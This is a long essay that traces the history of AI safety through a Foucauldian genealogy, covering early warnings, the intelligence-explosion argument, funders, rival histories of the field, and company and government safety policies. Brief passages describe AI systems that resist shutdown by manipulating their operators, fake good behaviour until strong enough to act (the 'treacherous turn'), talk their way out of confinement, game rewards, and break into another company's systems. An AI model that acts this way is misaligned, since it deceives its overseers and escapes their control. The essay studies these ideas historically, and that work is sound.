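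Foucault declined to take this last step himself. In a passage quoted in Oxford Brookes University's *critical approaches to law*, he says that critique doesn't have to end in "this, then, is what needs to be done". He expected prisons to change when the people with a stake in them fought over them, not when social workers thought of a plan. He is right that criticism doesn't require a plan, just as a patient can know that a drug is making her sick without knowing of a better one. But her doctor has to consider what will happen if she stops taking it, and a parliament thinking of closing prisons has to consider what will happen if it closes them.

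The choice of explanation also affects which remedies a critic will consider. Lichtenstein (2023), in *Explanation and evaluation in Foucault's genealogy of morality*, points out that most philosophical genealogists avoid historians' methods, whereas Foucault borrowed from them in the early 1970s. This widened the range of things a genealogist could evaluate and changes she could recommend. If prisons spread only because reformers had a theory of the soul, a critic might concentrate on the theory. If merchants' fear of theft from their warehouses also contributed, she might look at policing and property law too. Historical method can keep her from trying to reform the wrong thing, though it doesn't establish what is just.

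### Is this too little?

Rockhill thinks Foucault's style of genealogy is politically too weak. He says it suits "personal, local and partial modifications", but not changes to a whole system, least of all a revolution against capitalism. Foucault liked intellectuals to intervene occasionally on subjects they knew well, and tended to treat large-scale collective action as bad. Rockhill fears that this produces practices that live off a system without changing it. He proposes a "counter-history" that would cover the many different agents in any situation and treat values as openly political.

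The prison group is some evidence for both sides. It was a collective effort, and it campaigned for prisoners to have daily newspapers, which the French government began to allow in the summer of 1971. But the group broke up at the end of 1972, and the prisons stayed open. Newspapers are a partial change, as Rockhill would say, though they probably meant a lot to prisoners with years left to serve. Whether the group should have aimed at a revolution instead depends on how likely one was and what it would have put in place of prisons. A revolutionary needs the same further premises as someone who wants to close a prison, and many more, because he has more to replace.

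## Through which communities, funders and texts did AI safety ideas pass?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. People disagree about its boundaries, but much of its money has gone to work on existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects. Foucault had to trace the prison's ancestry through decrees, timetables and reformers' speeches. The founders of AI safety mostly argued on mailing lists and blogs, many of which are still online, so a historian can often check who read whom and who paid for the work.

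AI safety has several sources, some of which had nothing to do with philosophy. Some researchers, however, give the field a single beginning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, traces it to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", who did matter a great deal, and treats later technical research as an attempt to make their worries practical.

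### Early warnings

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote in a newspaper article that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine. It is hard to tell how far he was joking. In a talk in about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. He mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which develops the article's idea, so we know that Butler's warning influenced his.

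In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. He was impressed by a program that had learned to play draughts well enough to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have told it to do.

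Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has persuaded many of his colleagues to take the danger seriously, has quoted Wiener's warning. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI that lists a Czech play about robots and a thriller about a computer worm but leaves out Wiener. lukeprog was the username of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations in the field. He called the timeline incomplete, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody at the institute had read Wiener. But it does suggest that Wiener owes some of his present importance to later readers who recognised their own worry in his article.

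I. J. Good, a statistician and Turing's wartime colleague, came closest to proposing a field. In 1970 he explained why we might not be able to switch off a very intelligent machine. It could recommend older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs as its operators, then replace them with robots. He concluded that we would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as we do with politicians. He wanted someone to start an association to study the problem, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Little seems to have come of it. Foucault would want this failure in the record, like that of Plato's plans for Syracuse, because an association founded in the 1970s would probably have drawn its members from statistics and computing.

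### From a mailing list to Oxford

The people who did organise were mostly transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. In 1991 a group of them called the Extropians started a mailing list. According to lukeprog, its subscribers proposed many of the ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the archive now online starts in 1996. Historians therefore can't check who suggested what in the first five years, and will probably give too much credit to those who later published.

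Yudkowsky was a self-taught American who joined these discussions in his teens. In 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with money from two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to quickly build an AI more intelligent than people. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that the institute began working to counter the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such an AI might wipe out humanity. The change must have begun earlier, because in 2001 Yudkowsky published a long document on how to make an AI friendly. Nietzsche's rule about punishment applies here too, because nobody could work out from MIRI's later warnings why Yudkowsky had founded it.

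Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was also on the Extropian list. In 2002 he defined existential risk in a journal that transhumanists had founded. In 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject a base at a university until it closed in 2024 (*April 2024 News*, 2024). Oxford also sponsored a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, whose readers became known as rationalists. They published much of their work there without peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes this as a way to escape academia's baggage that may also have deprived the field of some of academia's strengths.

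Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider public, but people around the institute knew them before the book came out. In 2012 lukeprog cited the forthcoming book for the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He applied the phrase to Thomas J. Ryan's computer-worm thriller *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death and gathers power in secret. The plot does resemble Bostrom's idea, but the label makes Ryan look as if he was working towards Bostrom's theory. To show descent, a historian would need evidence that Bostrom or someone he talked to had read the novel.

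Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, had different beginnings. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief. In 2007 two hedge-fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to find the charities that achieved the most per dollar. A group at Oxford chose the name "effective altruism" in 2011. In 2012 Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute at length on LessWrong and declined to recommend donating to it. He later changed his mind about the risk, and within a few years he was directing more money to AI safety than anyone else.

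### How the intelligence explosion changed

One idea passed through most of these groups. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on automata that build other automata. He said that below a certain level of complexity each machine could make only simpler ones, but that above it the process could become "explosive". In 1959 Good used the word "explosion" more specifically, to describe what could follow when people put a machine to work designing a better one. Good may have heard about von Neumann's lectures, but they weren't published until 1966, and the shared word alone doesn't show that he had.

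In 1965 Good gave the argument its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good opened his article by saying that human survival depended on building this machine early. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated that sentence almost word for word, then added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant. In notes he wrote in 1998, Good himself suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

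The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He added other routes to superhuman intelligence, such as linking brains to computers, and used the word "singularity" for a point beyond which we can't predict events. He also argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up, because someone who thought a million times faster than their jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager, and the Singularity Institute took its name from the idea of the singularity.

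In a 2008 chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. This changed the argument, because a chain reaction can die out. Suppose that each improvement a program makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to a limited number in all:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

If *k* is 1.1, each round of improvements is larger than the last, and the fiftieth round after the first improvement contains about 117 (1.1⁵⁰). A small difference in *k* separates a program that soon stops improving from one that keeps improving. Good had written as if any machine able to design a better one would set off an explosion, whereas Yudkowsky's comparison raises the question of how large *k* would be.

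Bostrom turned the comparison into a general formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the machine does most of the work itself, a machine twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty doubles whenever intelligence does, intelligence grows at a constant rate. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply an explosion, and Bostrom needed separate arguments that the difficulty might be low at the crucial stage.

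From about 2015, a group around Karnofsky and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, expected the change to be more gradual. Christiano made this precise in 2018 by predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. As Campos and Schiff explain, people who held this view thought they could learn about dangerous AI step by step by experimenting on existing systems. MIRI's founders had thought there might not be enough time to do this.

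Some researchers still specialise in the intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, who had modelled it for Karnofsky's foundation, left in 2025 for Forethought, a research group whose newsletter is about how we should navigate "explosive AI progress". Good's sentence has become a research programme with paid staff, who disagree about his assumption of how hard each further improvement will be.

### Engineers and machine learning researchers

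Some AI safety ideas also came from efforts to prevent ordinary accidents. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field partly to safety engineering and cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a book on industrial accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that in complicated, tightly connected systems, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) draws on writing about the safety of aircraft and medicines as well as about existential risk. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) names two motives, the old worry about a singularity and the recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure.

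Researchers may have chosen these citations afterwards to give their ideas a respectable ancestry, as they may partly have done with Wiener. But at least one borrowing, the "safety case", is easy to document. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, British regulators began to require offshore operators to produce a safety case, a written argument that an installation is safe enough to run. Researchers at the British government's AI Safety Institute adapted the method for advanced AI in 2024 and named the industries it came from.

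The best-known meeting of the two lines is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues wrote. They imagined a cleaning robot that might go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects).
- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to work out what its owner wants when the owner can't check everything it does (scalable oversight).
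- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It uses habits from a factory floor in an office, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

*Mind the Gap!* treats the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries in practical form. That is partly right, since Christiano had been discussing those worries for years. But statisticians had been writing about distributional shift since at least 2000, and roboticists had their own literature on safe exploration. A graduate student could work on any of the five problems without having heard of the Extropians, and *Concrete Problems* itself says that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

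Conferences helped the groups mix. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico a landmark, and reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California. Between the two meetings, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Karnofsky's foundation.

### Who paid for the work

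Early funding for AI safety was small. In 2006 Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 to match other people's donations. In 2010 Yudkowsky, who feared that AI might kill everyone, introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. They were starting DeepMind, which became one of the leading companies trying to build AI, and Thiel became its first investor.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and asked to meet him. Two years later he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price and said that AI seemed more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price was about to move to Cambridge, where the two men and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 with about $200,000 from Tallinn. Without that meeting, Tallinn would no doubt have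 found another professor to work with, but perhaps not at Cambridge.

Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. The following January he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found. The institute used the money to fund 37 research projects that summer. Musk also helped to found OpenAI at the end of 2015. He and other donors pledged $1 billion to it, though Campos and Schiff write that they gave that amount. OpenAI later said that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

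Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It contributed to the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015, began its own programme under Karnofsky in 2016, and had given the field $330 million by 2023. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Critics say the grant sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

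Some small grants mattered as much as the large ones. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a 2019 grant of $250,000 to a side project run by some Stanford students. The project became MATS, a training programme whose first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in the field. Many people have therefore learned what AI safety is from this programme.

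Funding could also stop suddenly. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future. In November his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei had founded after leaving OpenAI. The bankruptcy administrators sold that stake in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion, which went to FTX's creditors.

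Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the best recent overview, as of 1 November 2026. Many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
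| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Eight others | $32 million | $238 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 percent in 2026. The 2026 share is probably too high, because the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Some grants may also be counted twice, and the forecasts change considerably. An earlier forecast, in a summer *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, was $350 million from Longview. But the table understates how much depends on one couple's fortune, because Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million recommended in this year's main round by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn once funded alone. All these figures cover only philanthropy and exclude what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research.

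AI companies may soon become the main source of philanthropic money too. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is more than 270 times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, though nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than global health or animal welfare. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a fund it owns, if stockholders approved. Pollard also reports that Amodei and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, got to know each other as doctoral students, when they shared a car to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing which charities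 do the most good.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. One of her examples is Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood's funders include Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some funders try to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient Giving normally donates the shares it acquires in them to a malaria charity, and the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

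### Two histories of the field

Scholars published two influential histories of these communities in April 2024, in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. One is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. They argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

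They studied four places where this community forms its members and ideas:

- **Forums and career advice.** They imagine a student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and ends up building language models at a technology company.
- **Forecasting.** Members like to put numbers on their expectations. In May 2013 lukeprog gave 75 percent odds that *Superintelligence* would appear between October 2013 and April 2014. It came out that July.
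- **Research papers.** Many of these circulate on the community's own websites.
- **Prize competitions.** The FTX Future Fund, for instance, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about the risks of AI.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography. The study found close networks, a shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which could lead members to think too much alike.

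This is fairly close to a study of descent, because Ahmed and her colleagues look for the several communities that came together and the everyday practices that keep them together. But they set out to describe one community and deliberately excluded neighbouring ones. Studying four sites where that community gathers will mostly find people who are already connected, and will miss many who came to AI safety from aviation or statistics. The study is therefore better evidence of how the community maintains its ideas than of where they all came from.

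The other history is by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The ideologies are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. They call the group TESCREAL, after the initials. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres relied on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and historical scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism.

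Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, followers of Francis Galton tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat the seven TESCREAL ideologies as an example of this second wave. They say that the ideologies share historical roots and members, expect either utopia or apocalypse, show the same discriminatory attitudes as the first eugenicists, and have great influence through rich supporters. In Jaiswal's summary, the ideologies "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics".

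Some of the evidence is strong. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email about intelligence he sent to the Extropian list in 1996. The list, the Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the Oxford institute also shared members, as Gebru and Torres say.

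The evidence for a common root is weaker. Effective altruism came largely from Singer's argument about famine and from two financial analysts comparing charities, and it took up AI later. The aim of building a machine with general intelligence is also older than the bundle. The scientists who named the field of artificial intelligence, in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence. But Legg helped popularise the term "AGI" while taking part in transhumanist discussions, and DeepMind got its first money through Yudkowsky. The bundle therefore explains quite well how some companies came to exist and how they describe their goal, but not why computer scientists first wanted such machines.

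Gebru and Torres describe a bundle of seven ideologies, which resembles the mixed ancestry that Foucault wanted historians to find, but they trace the whole bundle back to one beginning that is supposed to reveal its character. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, uses the word "rooted" for this relation. Although they find a shameful origin instead of the noble one that a search for an *Ursprung* usually finds, they still treat the first ancestor as the most important. They could keep nearly all their evidence and make the weaker claim that eugenics is one of several ancestors and reached the present through particular people and organisations. Whether such an ancestor discredits anything that AI safety researchers now believe is a separate question.

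Later writers have also stretched the claim. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses both histories to argue that AI safety neglects harms to Black people, and cites Gebru and Torres for the view that the AI safety movement's roots connect it to second-wave eugenics, though Gebru and Torres mainly asked why companies are trying to build AGI. Some people, such as Yudkowsky, belong to the histories of both AGI and AI safety, but engineers who write safety cases for AI systems use a method that came from the investigation of an oil fire.

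## Which conflicts changed what AI safety means?

Nietzsche thought that the procedure of punishment lasts even as people find new purposes for it. The purpose of the phrase "AI safety" has likewise changed several times in about fifteen years. People have used it to mean making a superintelligent machine benevolent, stopping a robot from breaking a vase, and finding out whether a chatbot can help hackers. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a "boundary object", something that groups with different aims can work on together without having to agree on its exact meaning.

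Foucault would expect each change in what "AI safety" means to come from one group seizing another's rules and using them for its own ends. But people also change what they mean by a word because they have learned something.

### From Friendly AI to alignment

Yudkowsky called the problem "Friendly AI". He imagined a machine that would rewrite its own program many times, and he wanted to give it goals that would stay good throughout. Nobody had such a machine, so this was work for mathematicians and philosophers. In 2014, MIRI and Stuart Russell were both writing about "aligning" machines with human values. The new term suggested a mechanical adjustment, like aligning a car's wheels, rather than the warm feelings that "friendly" had implied.

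Most academics still kept away from alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they had dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, gave them a way into the field. The paper, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025). This definition covers harms as small as a broken vase and as large as human extinction.

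In December 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. The boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players did. Philosophers had long imagined machines that followed the letter of an instruction and ignored its purpose. The program gave sceptics a real example, though it didn't show that such a machine would ever be dangerous.

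Christiano, for one, belonged to both sides, so it would be misleading to call this a seizure. Both sides benefited, because engineers began working on a problem the philosophers had raised. But MIRI lost something, because its staff thought the hardest difficulties would appear only in machines much cleverer than people, and nobody could study those difficulties by experimenting on existing systems.

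A later change in the meaning of AI safety attracted less attention. In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei and several colleagues wanted to teach machines goals that nobody could write down, so they trained programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour was better. By January 2022 OpenAI had used the method to make a language model follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of an earlier model more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI called this alignment too, and later that year it used the same method to build ChatGPT. Researchers had developed the method to control future machines, and now it also helped make a product that customers would pay for. Nietzsche's rule about purposes fits this change very well, but Foucault's claim about conflict does not, because the change didn't require one group to defeat another.

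### Two groups and one name

Other researchers were studying what AI systems already did to people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs. The programs were wrong about up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Researchers in this tradition mostly call their field AI ethics.

Many of them object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. *Mind the Gap!* calls this the distraction argument. It also describes a complaint from the other side, the scoping argument, that an engineer can't tell from a demand for "justice" what to change in a program.

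The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two others. The four replied that the letter ignored those harms in favour of imaginary ones. The letter had used their paper for a purpose they rejected, which is a small but clear case of what Foucault calls interpretation.

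*Whose Safety?* reports two replies by leading figures to such criticism. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, said that a digital intelligence that might replace us was a more serious threat than discrimination. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once we are extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Tegmark's point is true, but it settles the priorities only for someone who already thinks extinction is likely enough and that research can make it less likely.

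*Mind the Gap!* measured how separate the two groups are. It started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model classified as relevant. By this count, 44.6 percent of the remaining papers were purely about safety, 45.9 percent purely about ethics, and 9.5 percent mixed.

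The main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one group. The figure is 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, so it may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both. The reason is that a collaboration across the divide lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. For each one, there are 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 collaborations within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The overall share is therefore:

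(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation apparently leaves out everyone who has written on both subjects. They make up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. If the others had chosen their co-authors at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one group, so there is a real divide. But the people left out are on neither side of it, although a single ethics term in one abstract could be enough to count a safety researcher among them.

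*Mind the Gap!* also calls the connection between the groups fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the groups. Randomly shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" still gave a figure of 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence on a few people seems to be a feature of the whole network. The study leaves out journals, preprints and forums, and people can learn from each other's work without writing together.

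*Whose Safety?* found that over the same years, safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers at ten conferences and overtook ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, partly because the study classed research on discrimination as ethics. But it also found that 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, which reflects how people in the field work.

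Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer to define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice use a narrower one that covers mainly catastrophes, which makes work on bias seem to belong elsewhere. They also discuss defining AI safety by its method, as the part of safety engineering that deals with AI. That definition would exclude most philosophical arguments about superintelligence, as well as proposals for licensing AI models.

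They give two reasons for the broad definition. It explains why work on power-seeking machines and work on detecting unusual inputs belong to one field, and it makes governments less likely to overlook experts who could reduce harm. They add that the definition still has limits, since it excludes the question of who has a right to use AI to make decisions about other people. This is a sensible use of the name, but it wouldn't end the quarrel, because a funder with a million dollars would still have to choose between auditing software that screens job applicants and testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

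Neither group has persuaded the other. The growth of safety research doesn't show that its arguments were better, because the field also had generous funders and, after ChatGPT, much more to study.

### Companies write their own rules

In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy". OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so the next May. Each company names dangerous abilities, explains how it will test its models for them, and promises stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold. According to *Whose Safety?*, such frameworks have converged on three dangers: hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception, since it sends cases of unlawful discrimination "at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary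 use.

The companies gained much from this. They chose which dangers to address, set the thresholds and graded their own tests, and they could tell governments that they already had rules. They could also present themselves as the responsible people in a dangerous business. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of catastrophe and then say they must build the technology quickly, before someone worse does. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company was much more willing to approve claims about AI's benefits than claims about its drawbacks. That is one person's account, but any company that reviews its own employees' research would face the same pressure.

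AI companies made safety promises that could put them at a disadvantage. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it turned on stricter protections, as its policy required. OpenAI gave itself more flexibility, writing in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition makes such promises hard to keep, so a promise offers much less protection if the company can abandon it in response to competition.

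Legislators then gave the companies' documents legal force. A law that California's governor signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework of this kind and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A prosecutor could now use a company's own policy against it. This looks like Foucault's pattern, and like the history of the English jury, but the reversal is incomplete because the companies still write most of the rules they have to obey.

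The companies also hadn't simply stolen the vocabulary of safety. Amodei had helped write *Concrete Problems* before he ran Anthropic, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had promoted policies in which a company decides in advance what would make it stop. The argument for such policies was good whoever made it, but it doesn't explain why the companies left out discrimination, since they could have set a threshold for that too.

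### From safety to security

Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute at a summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* quotes I. J. Good's remark that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" and says the institute should "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A statement to Parliament that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), promised to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to loss of control. People already disagreed about which risks to emphasise. During the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs. Wang reports that Harris asked whether that was not "existential for her".

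On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announces a new team to study criminal misuse, such as AI-made images of child abuse. Yet it quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth may have been right about how the staff spent their time, but the government had promised more than security work in its 2023 statement. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described the change as a turn towards defence, because the institute would now work with the defence ministry's laboratory.

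The British announcement gives no evidence that bias had become less harmful. Better evidence about weapons is a reason to hire people who understand them, and could justify moving staff if money is short, but the government didn't make that argument. The timing suggests another influence, since three days earlier the new American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

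The United States renamed its own AI safety institute on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complains that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation received mostly national-security tasks, including testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. That is a fair description of the testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the old institute examine their models before release. But the centre also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad,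 which has little to do with safety on any of the definitions discussed so far.

A larger change came in 2026. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that President Trump, in his first hours back in office, had cancelled an order that made AI companies share their safety tests with the government. But after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026, the administration began to want an early look at such models. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. He signed a version on 2 June. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* noted that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, but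 called the order a win for the administration's "safety contingent".

The word "safety" doesn't appear in the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

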